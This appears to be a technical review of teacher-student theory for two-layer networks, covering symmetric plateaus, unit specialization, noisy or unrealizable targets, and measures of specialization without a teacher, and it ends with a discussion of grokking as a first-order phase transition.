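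The staircase is less well supported than the error laws. Its derivation is heuristic and assumes that the other features together act as Gaussian noise and that each overlap settles at a definite value. Nguyen and Barbier checked the predicted overlaps and errors by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but they started the first k_c student vectors at the teacher's values and the others at random. The simulations therefore confirm the predictions for a given k_c but do not test the value of k_c or where the jumps occur. For two hidden layers, they also started the whole first layer at the teacher's weights.

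### Does the symmetric plateau survive?

Zhou and colleagues studied training directly, using online gradient descent at extensive width. Their teacher is noiseless, and all output weights are fixed and equal. They track the distribution of the overlaps rather than each overlap separately. Early in training this distribution is Gaussian, and its mean and mean square obey closed equations. At learning rate η, the student learns the teacher's linear part after about d/η examples and its quadratic part, if there is one, after about d²/η. The loss then stays on a plateau until specialization begins, when the Gaussian description fails. Nobody has found a short closed description to replace it.

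Wide networks still have a plateau before specialization, but their student units do not all behave alike there, unlike those on the committee machine's symmetric plateau. When the activation has a quadratic part, the student's weight vectors on this plateau match the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the units, so each student vector is a blend of many teacher vectors. The student-teacher overlaps have a common average of order 1/k but scatter around it by about k^(−1/2). For k = d = 100, the average is about 0.01 and the scatter is about 0.1, so the overlaps are far from equal.

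A test for similar units before a jump and distinct units after it could therefore miss specialization in a wide network, where the units are already nearly perpendicular on the plateau. Their weights are more like those of units searching for a hidden direction. The escape also follows a similar law, in which a student unit's largest overlap ω grows at a rate proportional to ω^(r−1), where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. This degree is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU.

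Each unit's largest starting overlap is slightly higher in a wider network, because the largest of k random overlaps is about √(2 ln k) times a typical one. For k = d = 10,000, the largest is about 0.04 and a typical one is 0.01. If r is 3, growth from 0.1 to 1 takes about 40 percent of the total time to reach 1 at this size and about 5 percent at k = d = 1,000,000, compared with a half and a third in the two-unit committee machine. A single unit's transition therefore sharpens much faster with size in a wide network, but the loss falls more gradually than any one unit's transition would suggest, because units with different starting overlaps make the transition at different times.

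The wait also grows faster than the information limit. Ignoring logarithms, doubling both width and input dimension multiplies the number of examples by:

| Setting | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal learner, equal output weights | 4 | 4 |
| Online training, fixed learning rate | 5.7 | 8 |
| Online training, learning rate lowered to control noise | 8 | 16 |

In simulations with up to 560 hidden units and inputs, the waiting times followed the fixed-rate law for values of r from 3 to 6. Zhou and colleagues had expected noise to force lower learning rates in larger networks. They attribute the better result to quadratic shielding. When noise pushes the student away from the linear and quadratic parts it has learned, training quickly corrects the error, so less noise accumulates. For ReLU, they estimate that this permits a learning rate about 75 times higher. The estimate assumes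 that the correction keeps the weights close to the plateau state. Their measurements of how the overlaps drift support this assumption but do not prove it.

These waits grow as powers of the width, whereas Barbier and colleagues saw training times grow exponentially. The two findings are compatible because online training draws far more than d² examples, while a learner with a fixed set of about d² examples has to find the specialized state from much less information.

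Specialization can also end imperfectly. A ReLU student unit can grow towards a teacher unit or towards its opposite, and Zhou and colleagues found that when the output weights are fixed, ReLU students stay stuck with some units reversed. Tanh students eventually align correctly.

This model does not show whether many separate transitions during training would blend into a smooth loss curve, because all its output weights are equal. Nguyen and Barbier cite earlier work in which online training learns features in sequence, but the teachers in that work have far fewer hidden units than input dimensions.

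## Noisy targets and targets the student cannot match

Most of the calculations so far assume that the labels are exact and that the student can match the teacher perfectly. Real labels contain errors, and no small network is known to reproduce them. The effect on the plateau and on specialization depends on which assumption fails and how. The labels may be noisy, the student may have the wrong number or kind of units, or there may be no teacher.

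### Noise in the labels

Saad and Solla found in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks* that the committee machine still specializes after a symmetric plateau when every label contains independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The noise averages out of the equation for the student-teacher overlaps R, but it adds a term η²σ²⟨g′(xᵢ)g′(xₖ)⟩ to the equation for the student-student overlaps Q. Noise therefore lengthens the student's weight vectors without turning them towards the teacher. It raises the generalization error on the plateau by an amount proportional to ησ². A little noise shortens the plateau, but a lot lengthens it.

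After specialization, each noisy step still adds a small random component to every weight vector, and the averaged gradient shrinks it again. The additions are proportional to η²σ² and the shrinkage to η, so the squared length of this component settles near ησ²/2. The remaining error, measured against clean labels, is

ε = (√3/6π) ησ²K ≈ 0.092 ησ²K.

For two units with η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1, that is 0.0018, about a sixth of the noiseless plateau error of 0.0116. The error goes to zero only if the learning rate does, but a small learning rate prolongs the plateau. Saad and Solla therefore suggest lowering η only after specialization has begun. In their runs, the error fell fastest when η decreased as one over the square root of the training time.

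Noise inside the teacher's hidden units is more harmful. It doesn't change the length of the plateau, but some error remains even as η goes to zero. Averaging over the noise flattens each teacher unit's response curve, and the student learns the flatter curve.

Saad and Solla found that weight decay prolongs the plateau, and that above a certain strength it makes the symmetric state stable, so the student never specializes.

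### Two student units, three teacher units

A student with too few units goes through the same stages. With two student units, three perpendicular teacher units of length one, and all output weights fixed at 1, Saad and Solla's formula gives 0.42 for every student-teacher overlap on the plateau. Linearizing their equations there gives an escape time constant of 18.3/η. This is between the 15.2/η for a student and teacher with two units each and the 21.7/η for a student and teacher with three units each, so the missing unit hardly affects the escape.

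Having fewer hidden units than the teacher does affect the student's final state. With two student units and three teacher units, minimizing Saad and Solla's error formula gives a student in which each unit mostly copies a different teacher unit and both share the third. Which teacher unit they share depends on chance. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) found that if the output weights are trainable, one student unit instead copies a teacher unit exactly, while the other averages the remaining two and doubles its output weight.

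| State | Overlaps of unit 1 with B₁, B₂, B₃ | Overlaps of unit 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, fixed output weights | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.0235 |
| End, fixed output weights | 0.89, 0.09, 0.48 | 0.09, 0.89, 0.48 | 0.0166 |
| End, trained output weights | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.0116 |

With fixed output weights, specialization removes only 29 percent of the plateau error. With trained output weights, the final error equals the plateau error of a two-unit student learning from a two-unit teacher, because the averaging unit computes the same function as two identical units. This student has too few units, so its training ends at a solution that would be a saddle for a student with enough.

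The term "matched overlap" becomes ambiguous here. In the second row of the table, R − S is 0.80, which looks like nearly complete specialization only because S leaves out the shared teacher unit B₃. In the third row, unit 2 overlaps equally with B₂ and B₃, so either could count as its match. The overlap between the two student units, divided by their lengths, avoids this ambiguity. It is 1 on the plateau, 0.38 at the end with fixed output weights and 0 at the end with trained ones.

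In larger networks, the size of the drop in error depends on the ratio of the student's width to the teacher's. Scarpetta and Saad, in *On-Line Learning of Unrealizable Tasks*, calculated that a wide student with fixed output weights keeps an error of about 0.0075 for each teacher unit it lacks. The plateau error is about 0.0075 per teacher unit, so a student with half as many units as the teacher removes only half of the plateau error when it specializes.

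When the output weights are trained, the ratio of student to teacher units also affects what each student unit learns. Şimşek and colleagues trained students with 8, 12 and 16 units from 20 random starts each. When the student had less than about 46 percent as many units as the teacher, all but one of its units each copied a teacher unit, and the last averaged the remaining teacher units. Above about 60 percent, every student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit. Between these thresholds, both outcomes occurred.

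*Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Sporre) found that, for two kinds of large network with binary weights, learning from a larger teacher is equivalent at equilibrium to learning from data with Gaussian noise. In online training of the committee machine, however, lowering the learning rate removes the error due to label noise but not the error due to the student having too few units.

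### Surplus units

With fixed output weights of 1, surplus units shrink to zero and add no error when the labels are noiseless, but label noise keeps them from vanishing completely. Goldt and colleagues calculated that, at small learning rates, each surplus unit adds ησ²/(2π) to the final error. This is about 1.7 times what a useful unit adds, because a useful unit is partly saturated and so responds less to random changes in its weights.

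Training the output weights as well makes surplus units useful. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units copied one teacher unit and three copied the other, and each group's output weights added up to that of the teacher unit it copied. Each group averages several noisy estimates of the same unit, so the final error falls as the student gets wider. But very wide students can get stuck on another long plateau, with their units divided unevenly between the teacher units. Goldt and colleagues found no such improvement with width in ReLU networks, possibly because ReLU units do not specialize one to one.

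Student units also share teacher units in the rescaled networks of Richert and colleagues. When two student units copy the same teacher unit, a small increase in one's overlap with it and an equal decrease in the other's cancel in the output, so the gradient hardly corrects either change. The error then falls like 1/α² after specialization instead of exponentially. Surplus units therefore slow the end of training, in addition to lengthening the plateau.

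### A different activation or architecture

Oostwal and colleagues list mismatched activation functions among the cases still to be studied. Symmetry is enough to settle one such case, in which the teacher has two ReLU units and the student has erf units without biases. A ReLU unit with pre-activation y outputs y/2 + |y|/2. Reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the student's output but leaves |y| unchanged, so the student's output is uncorrelated with |y| whatever its weights. The student can learn only (y₁ + y₂)/2, which depends on the teacher's weight vectors only through their sum, B₁ + B₂. At small learning rates, the averaged gradient also depends only on this sum, so the student never specializes to either teacher unit, and 62 percent of the error at zero weights remains. Biases in the student would remove this obstacle by breaking the sign symmetry.

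A mismatch in architecture can be milder, as in the hidden manifold model, where the student still specializes although it never sees the latent variables that the teacher uses. Goldt and colleagues found that some error usually remains and that the learning rate barely affects its size. Reducing the learning rate late in training is therefore a simple way to check whether residual error comes mainly from label noise or from a mismatch.

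### Which teachers students recover

Even a student with the right number and kind of units can fail to learn its teacher. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of ReLU teacher with 2 to 16 units and 2 to 16 input dimensions. The first kind has weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible, and half of its output weights are negative. The second has random weights. The third has weight vectors that lie in a narrow cone, and its output weights are all positive. For each teacher, they trained 50 students on 10,000 examples and counted how many reached essentially zero loss.

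Students recovered the dissimilar teachers most often in almost every setting, and the similar ones least often. Softplus and tanh networks gave similar results. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more units and more often when there were more inputs. Both the directions and the signs mattered, because changing only the signs of either the similar or the dissimilar teachers gave success rates only slightly above those for the unchanged similar teachers.

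Some students failed because a unit's threshold moved beyond all the data, which left the unit always off or always linear. Others got stuck in a local minimum even though every threshold stayed within the data. In a simplified two-unit case, both student units had copied the same teacher unit. Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly considerably reduced the first kind of failure, but switching to Adam did not improve success rates.

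In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, similar teacher units were harder for the student to learn than dissimilar ones. They point out that one might have expected the opposite, because the student could learn the similar units' common direction first and differentiate afterwards, which is the sequence specialization theory describes. They suggest that dissimilar teacher units pull different student units in different directions from the start. If so, a network can develop specialized units without passing through a symmetric plateau. However, the experiments measured only final outcomes and used far fewer inputs than the theory assumes.

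### Symmetry breaking without a teacher

The main conceptual objection to applying the theory more widely is that it defines specialization relative to a teacher's hidden units. Datasets of photographs or text provide target outputs, such as labels or next words, but no teacher hidden units. R − S is then undefined, and a network trained on such data cannot be said to have specialized in the theory's sense.

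Permutation symmetry can nevertheless break without a teacher. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied wide networks that classify a fixed set of random inputs with random labels, so there is no rule to learn. With few examples, the weight settings that fit the data form one connected region, and a network can swap two units' roles without leaving it. With more examples, the region splits into separate parts that differ in which unit plays which role. This transition is continuous for ReLU and occurs at about 0.90 examples per weight, while for erf it is discontinuous and occurs at about 4.14.

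This calculation uses the replica method and describes typical solutions, so it does not show whether training has a plateau. Random labels are unrelated to the inputs, so if every example is fresh, there is nothing to learn and this kind of transition cannot occur. The result answers only part of the objection, because the symmetry breaking does not require a teacher but the formulas for the plateau's height and length do.

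### What could serve as the teacher

One reply is to treat a larger trained network as the teacher. A wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so such a teacher always exists in principle, though the student then has too few units to match it. In distillation, the large network is the teacher, because a small network trains on its outputs. This reply assumes that the large network's units are the right ones to compare with, but other large networks may compute nearly the same function with different units. *Student Specialization in Deep ReLU Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2019) gives conditions under which some student unit must align with a given teacher unit. They include that no two teacher units are nearly aligned and that enough of the data near the teacher unit's threshold activates some student unit. A trained network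 need not meet these conditions. Its units may also differ in importance, and in that case Saad and Solla found a sequence of escapes instead of a single one.

Another candidate is the features that networks learn repeatedly from different random starts. This assumes that the features recur because of a regularity in the data, and that each corresponds to a unit or direction that researchers can identify. The first assumption can fail, as in Nishiyama and Ohzeki's model, where solutions in the same region have similar units once the symmetry has broken, even though the labels are random. The same problem arises in the memorization state that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found. A convincing test would therefore train the networks on separate data samples as well as from separate starts.

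The latent structure of the data could also serve as the teacher, as in the hidden manifold model. The overlaps in that model compare the teacher's weights on the latent variables with the student's weights expressed in the same variables. Goldt and colleagues expect that exactly how the labels depend on the latent variables is not crucial for their experiments. But the overlaps are defined only if the labels come from a small network acting on known latent variables. A generative model of images can provide latent variables, but not the hidden units of a network that computes the labels.

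*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) measures, without a reference network, how much harder it becomes for a layer to implement its functions if they are reassigned among its units. In a fully symmetric layer, the reassignment makes no difference.

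## Measuring specialization in networks that have no teacher

R − S is undefined without a teacher, so measuring specialization in a network trained on text or photographs requires a substitute. The substitute must stay the same when the hidden units are renumbered and have a known value for an unspecialized network. It must also change before or as the loss drops, since a later change cannot have caused the drop.

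Agreement between two networks' predictions does not depend on how their units are numbered, but it provides no information about those units. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 113. Pairs of copies agreed on 2.3 percent of the unseen sums before they generalized and on all of the sums afterwards, as any two networks with perfect accuracy must.

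### Matching units to a reference network

Suppose a trained network replaces the teacher as the reference, and the overlap matrix has a row for each of two student units and a column for each of two reference units. If the matrix is [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]], the matched overlaps average R = 0.85 and the unmatched ones average S = 0.15, so R − S = 0.70. If it is [[0.52, 0.48], [0.50, 0.50]], the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, so R − S = 0.02.

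This calculation assumes that student unit 1 corresponds to reference unit 1. In practice nobody knows the correspondence, so researchers search for the best one. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method for assignment problems, to minimize the total squared distance between matched vectors. To align several networks at once, it matches each one to their average, recomputes the average and repeats. The networks had 256 or 1,024 hidden units.

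Choosing the best match biases the score upward. With two units, swapping the assignment flips the score's sign, so choosing the better assignment amounts to taking the absolute value. Suppose all four true overlaps are equal, but each measured overlap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about the size of a chance overlap between vectors in 100 dimensions. The score then averages zero with a fixed assignment but 0.08 with the better one. In this case, a score of 0.02 is no evidence of specialization, while 0.70 is strong evidence.

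The more units a network has, the more likely one of them is to overlap strongly with a given direction by chance. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, but the closest of 512 random directions to a given one overlaps with it by a little over 0.25. When Opus and Lu matched the units of two independently trained networks, the overlap between all their weights rose from −0.001 to 0.18. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of that rise comes from the matching itself.

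Running the same search on networks known to be unspecialized, and subtracting the result, corrects for the search itself. But a baseline from random weights does not correct for anything that all the units have in common. On the two-unit committee machine's symmetric plateau, every student-teacher overlap is 0.41, far above chance in a large network, even though the units are still unspecialized. A usable score therefore has to subtract both the random baseline and the overlaps between unmatched units.

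Matching is also unstable near a symmetric plateau, because all assignments score almost equally well and a tiny change in the weights can switch which one scores best. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) handles a similar problem in sequentially sampled networks by matching each sample to the previous one and combining the successive permutations. This separates real exchanges of roles from unstable matching.

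A network's own final weights can also serve as the reference. Each unit keeps its index throughout training, so there is no need to search for which units match. With this reference, R − S always rises to its final value, so only its path is informative. Specialization theory predicts that R − S stays near zero for most of the plateau and starts to grow before the loss falls. The final weights still contain part of the initial weights, which raises the matched overlaps from the start, so the comparison should exclude that part.

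### Comparing units within one network

Comparing a network's units with one another avoids the matching problem. The normalized overlap between two units falls from 1 on the symmetric plateau to 0 once they match perpendicular teacher units. But units can be perpendicular without being specialized, as a two-unit example shows. All vectors here have length one. R − S uses absolute values because flipping the sign of all the weights of an S-shaped unit leaves its contribution unchanged.

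| Directions of the two units | R − S | Overlap between the units |
|---|---|---|
| both along B₁ + B₂ | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ + B₂ and B₁ − B₂ | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ and B₂ | 1 | 0 |

The middle row resembles the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found in wide networks, where each student vector blends many teacher vectors. An experiment needs to measure both the overlap between units and R − S, because the overlap alone cannot distinguish this state from specialization, and R − S alone cannot distinguish it from the symmetric plateau.

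Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, measure how far a network is from a symmetric configuration. They project the weights θ onto the nearest weights Pθ that the symmetry leaves unchanged, then compute

Δ = ‖θ − Pθ‖².

When the symmetry is the exchange of two units, the projection replaces both units' incoming and outgoing weights with their average, so Δ is half the squared distance between the units' weights. The symmetry counts as broken when Δ exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.05 and 0.2.

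They tested this on a teacher and a student with five layers, 64 tanh units per layer and 300 training examples. They sorted the first-layer units by the size of their weights and compared the 63 pairs of neighbors instead of all 2,016 pairs. The student started near zero, with an average distance of about 10⁻⁴. Pairs crossed the threshold around when the loss fell quickly, and few crossed while it was flat.

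This fits specialization, but it also fits the escape from small initial weights. A student with weights near zero is close to every symmetric configuration, so the distances between its units grow whenever its weights do. The fixed threshold adds to the ambiguity. Ignoring outgoing weights, two perpendicular units of length 0.1 have Δ = 0.01 and count as symmetric, although they compute different things. Two ReLU units that point the same way, with lengths 1 and 2, have Δ = 0.5 and count as broken, although one output is twice the other. Dividing each unit's weight vector by its length before computing Δ fixes both cases.

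The exact threshold matters less for timing. If the difference between two units grows exponentially at rate λ, then Δ grows at rate 2λ, and raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 delays the crossing by only 0.7/λ. But thresholds do not carry over between networks. Ziyin and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for a five-layer network with 512 units per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. They found more broken symmetries in the early layers than in the later ones, but they examined only trained networks, so they could not relate symmetry breaking to a drop in the loss.

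Distances between weights can also miss a symmetry. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained three-layer ReLU networks on labels from a simple ReLU teacher. The learned weights had only trivial symmetry, yet many eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) coincided because of a symmetry not visible in the weights. A large Δ therefore shows that two units differ, but it doesn't establish that the network has left every symmetric state.

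### Independently trained language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured shared neurons in real language models by comparing activations instead of weights. They used two sizes of GPT-2, with five copies of each size that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another copy. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons. The excess correlation is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the other copies.

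Both searches choose from the same number of candidates, so the selection bias largely cancels. The excess is also 0 on a symmetric plateau, as it should be. If all units in a layer behave identically, mixing them changes only sign and scale, so both maxima are 1.

On 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3 percent) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2 percent in GPT2-small and 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold for this measure. They found that the neurons above 0.5 were usually inactive but occasionally very active, whereas the pre-activations of the other neurons had roughly the skew and kurtosis of a Gaussian. The order-parameter equations assume Gaussian pre-activations, so they are least suited to the neurons above 0.5, which have the clearest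 roles.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same measure to GPT-2 Small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold:

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 300,000 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

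Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the percentage of neurons counted as shared almost fivefold, while 200,000 steps of training change it by about a fifth. Most of the shared neurons already existed at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the data cannot show whether they emerged before, during or after an early drop in the loss. More than 80 percent of these neurons still qualified at later checkpoints.

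A low excess correlation does not rule out specialization. Units may take on different roles in each run, or the runs may learn the same features but spread them over many units.

### Shared subspaces

Comparing subspaces can detect features that are spread over several units. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* takes the k leading input directions of each network's first-layer weights, the right singular vectors with the largest singular values. If the columns of U and V are these directions for two runs, the overlap is

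q_k = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖².

The overlap between the two subspaces is 1 if they coincide and about k/D if they are random, where k is the dimension of each subspace and D is the number of inputs. Rotating the hidden units among themselves doesn't change the overlap, so computing it doesn't require matching individual units.

The experiments trained ReLU networks with one or three hidden layers, the first with 256 units, to predict age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. Each image had 12,288 input values, so the random baseline for ten directions is only 0.0008. Where training worked well, independent runs shared many directions. When the step size was somewhat too large, they shared mainly the leading direction, which closely matched the leading principal component of the photographs.

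Networks can exceed the random baseline of k/D by learning the data's covariance, even if they learn little about the task. Training on shuffled labels would give a better baseline.

Subspace overlap can also be high without specialization. On the two-unit committee machine's plateau, two runs share the direction B₁ + B₂, while their second directions are initially unrelated, so q₂ starts near one half. At the end of training, both runs span B₁ and B₂, and q₂ is 1. But q₂ would also be 1 if the units pointed along B₁ + B₂ and B₁ − B₂, so a value of 1 shows that the network has found the missing direction, not that each unit has its own role.

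### Width and ablation

Comparing the errors of networks of different widths, as Goldt and colleagues did on image data, also needs no teacher. The comparison does not depend on how the units are numbered, and the error of a one-unit network is a natural baseline. But because the test relies on the error, it cannot reveal progress while the error is still flat.

Ablation, or removing units and recording the effect, can reveal what each unit does. Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all the shared neurons to zero in one run and those of all the other neurons to zero in another. Removing the shared neurons, about 5 percent of the total, changed the model's predictions far more than removing the rest, and the effect was largest in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that shared neurons tend to have large weights, which may explain part of this difference.

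A neuron whose removal has a large effect may still do the same thing as its neighbors. To test whether units have distinct functions, one can remove them one at a time and compare which inputs each removal affects. In a committee machine, removing unit i changes the output by g(xᵢ). On the symmetric plateau, these changes are perfectly correlated between units across inputs. After the units specialize to perpendicular teacher units, the changes are uncorrelated. The same test could be applied to a deep network, although later layers may respond to a missing unit in ways that obscure its original role.

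### Inner layers and attention

First-layer weights are easier to compare than inner ones because every copy of the network receives the same inputs in the same order, while the order of an inner layer's inputs can differ between copies. Reordering an inner layer's units also requires reordering their biases and the next layer's incoming weights. The code that Opus and Lu used left out the biases, so their aligned networks no longer computed the original functions. They had checked the code by scrambling a network and restoring it with the same code, but this test succeeds even if the scrambled network no longer works. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the permutation would have exposed the error.

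They therefore recorded their planned test as undetermined. Across the onset of generalization, the overlaps between copies became 5.6 times as spread out, but the faulty alignment could have caused some or all of this. They also did not analyze control networks at matching times, so continued training with weight decay is another possible cause.

Even after the correct permutation matches the units of two networks, their weights can differ without changing the function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 changes its distance to other units but not what the network computes. Correlations between activations are unaffected by this rescaling. In a transformer, all layers read from and add to a common vector, the residual stream, so an alignment has to reorder its coordinates in the same way everywhere. If no component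 treats those coordinates separately, even a rotation of the whole stream leaves the function unchanged, so individual coordinates have no meaning that two copies could share.

Attention heads have a similar freedom in their weights. The score between two positions depends on the query weights W_Q and key weights W_K only through their product, so replacing them with W_Q M and M⁻¹W_K leaves the score unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Comparing the products removes the ambiguity, and the same approach works for the value and output weights.

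Ziyin and colleagues tried to measure symmetry in attention directly and found similar amounts in two image transformers trained on ImageNet, ViT-Base and ViT-Large. They define a symmetric direction as one in which the query and key weights both vanish. But their formula counts every direction in which the two have nearly equal strength, so it does not distinguish directions where both vanish from directions where both are strong. Other candidate measures compare whole heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses cosine similarity, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses a measure of each head's complexity.

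### What would support or refute a specialization account

Finding specialized units at the end of training is weak evidence that the network escaped a symmetric plateau. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed a linear network with two hidden units learning a single task. The unit whose output weight is larger relative to its incoming weights learns faster. If it finishes before the other has begun, it learns the whole task and the other goes unused. They count this as specialization, although the units never had to leave a symmetric plateau.

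Unspecialized units at the end of training are equally weak evidence against the theory in general. Jarvis and colleagues chose initial weights that led a student with ReLU activations to specialize and one with S-shaped activations not to, the reverse of the usual pattern. The outcome of one run may therefore reflect its initialization more than its architecture.

The timing of the separation is more informative. If specialization explains the transition in a narrow network, the units' normalized overlap should be near 1 early in the plateau, and the difference between them should grow exponentially while the loss is still flat. The loss should fall when this difference becomes large. In a wide network, the units may be nearly perpendicular throughout, so the prediction applies instead to R − S, measured against a reference network or the network's own final weights.

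The strongest support for the specialization explanation would come from showing that changing the differences between units changes when the jump occurs. An experimenter could save a network during the plateau, increase the existing differences between its units while keeping the overall weight scale fixed, and resume training. If the explanation is right, the jump should come earlier, and reducing the differences should delay it. The control would be an equally large random change that does not separate the units. Ziyin and colleagues describe another intervention, which adds fixed random terms to the model to remove its permutation symmetry. They used it on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 but examined the final representations, not the timing of any jump.

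Specialization can be ruled out as the cause of a jump if the relevant units stayed alike throughout it, or if they had taken on their final roles long before it. If separating the units does not change when the jump happens, that is also strong evidence against specialization, provided the experiment separated the right units. This is hard to guarantee in a large model, where the relevant units may be neurons, attention heads or directions spread over many of both.

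## Grokking as a specialization transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, make the strongest case that grokking is a specialization transition. They calculated how strongly hidden neurons align with a teacher at equilibrium and found a first-order transition, in which a neuron's typical alignment jumps.

### A kernel that adapts to the task

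A hidden layer's kernel measures how similarly the layer responds to each pair of inputs. In the usual infinite-width limit, the kernel keeps its values from the random initial weights throughout training, so the network fits its targets with fixed features. Learning a cubic function of d inputs this way takes on the order of d³ examples.

The adaptive-kernel approach lets the kernel change during training. It assumes that each neuron responds only to the network's average error. This error determines the distribution of the neurons' weights, the weights determine the kernel, and the kernel determines the error, so Rubin and colleagues solve for all three together.

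Their first teacher has a single direction w* of length one. With z = w*·x and d independent Gaussian inputs, the label is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

The student has N erf units with trainable output weights. It trains with weight decay and noise of strength σ² on n fixed examples until it reaches equilibrium. Let Φ be the overlap of one neuron's weight vector with w*. The probability of a given Φ is proportional to exp(−d × E(Φ)), and with the weight variance used in the experiments,

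E(Φ) = Φ² − (u/π) × Φ²/(1 + Φ²) × (b − cΦ²/(1 + Φ²))².

The first term is the cost of having weights along w*, and the second is the benefit of reducing the error. The numbers b and c are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the network has not yet learned. The control variable is

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where σ_a²/N is the variance of the output weights before training. Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, and halving the width doubles it.

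When u is small, E has a single minimum at Φ = 0. For ε = −0.3, an aligned erf unit supplies some of the cubic part because its cubic part has the same sign as the teacher's. If the network has learned none of the cubic part, the last bracket rises from b at Φ = 0 to b + 0.15 at Φ = 1. Strong alignment therefore brings a disproportionate benefit, and separate minima form near Φ = ±1 as u grows. They become as deep as the minimum at Φ = 0 when u reaches about 30.2. The factor d makes the change sharp. For d = 150, a difference of 0.05 in E makes one state about 1,800 times as likely as the other.

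This gives three phases. Below the critical u, all neurons fluctuate around Φ = 0. Above it, some neurons are aligned and the rest are not, like droplets in a vapor. The two groups coexist because each neuron that aligns reduces the error, so the others benefit less from aligning. At still larger u, all neurons are aligned.

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of four sizes. The reference size had 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As the size grew, a sharp change developed near σ² = 0.18, where the formula gives u = 30.2. The noise levels they list on either side are 0.15 and 0.2, so the training runs alone show only that the threshold lies between u = 24.5 and u = 43.5. Better evidence for the theory is that the measured distribution of Φ across neurons approached the predicted one in larger networks. The networks also began to learn the cubic part from 3,000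 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000.

### The modular-addition teacher

In modular addition, the target is the remainder of the sum of two numbers after division by a prime P. The student in this calculation squares its pre-activations. A Fourier transform turns each neuron's weights into a sum of waves over the P possible numbers. If x is a neuron's squared amplitude at one frequency, equal for both numbers, the energy for that frequency is

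P × (x − ua²x² + γx³/3).

Here a is the fraction of the target still unlearned, and u = 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴). The transition is first-order because the benefit starts at order x² and the cost at order x, so x = 0 remains a minimum and any competing minimum has to form away from it.

The γ term is an extra penalty on large weights that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the frequencies separate. Without it, the energy would fall without limit at large x. The threshold, where the two minima are equal, is near u = 2√(γ/3), so it depends on a penalty that ordinary training lacks. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty.

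For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase runs from σ² = 0.227 down to 0.175. Over that range, u rises by 68 percent and the remaining error falls by 30 percent. The error therefore has a kink at the transition but no jump, even though each neuron is either near zero or far from it. Rubin and colleagues did not train modular-addition networks themselves, but compared the result with published experiments.

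### From equilibrium to a delay

These equations describe how the final state depends on data, noise and width, but grokking usually refers to a delay within one training run. To connect the two, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples, for seven million passes through the data. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 units quadruples u. In the narrower networks, the energy developed new minima, and at 700 units the test loss stayed high for a long time before dropping sharply. So the equilibrium transition and the delay appeared together, but the theory does not predict how long the delay lasts.

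The theory may not predict the shape of the transition correctly. Near the threshold, Φ = 0 is still a minimum, so a neuron has to cross a barrier whose height grows with d. If neurons crossed independently, a few would align early and the number would rise steadily. Some further mechanism would be needed to explain a long delay after which the neurons align together.

The main approximation replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. This makes training and test error equal, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that it removes the generalization effects associated with grokking. The modular-addition calculation also trains on the whole addition table, which leaves no examples for testing. The 600-example runs do have a gap between training and test error, but that evidence is experimental, because the theory omits the effects of reusing examples.

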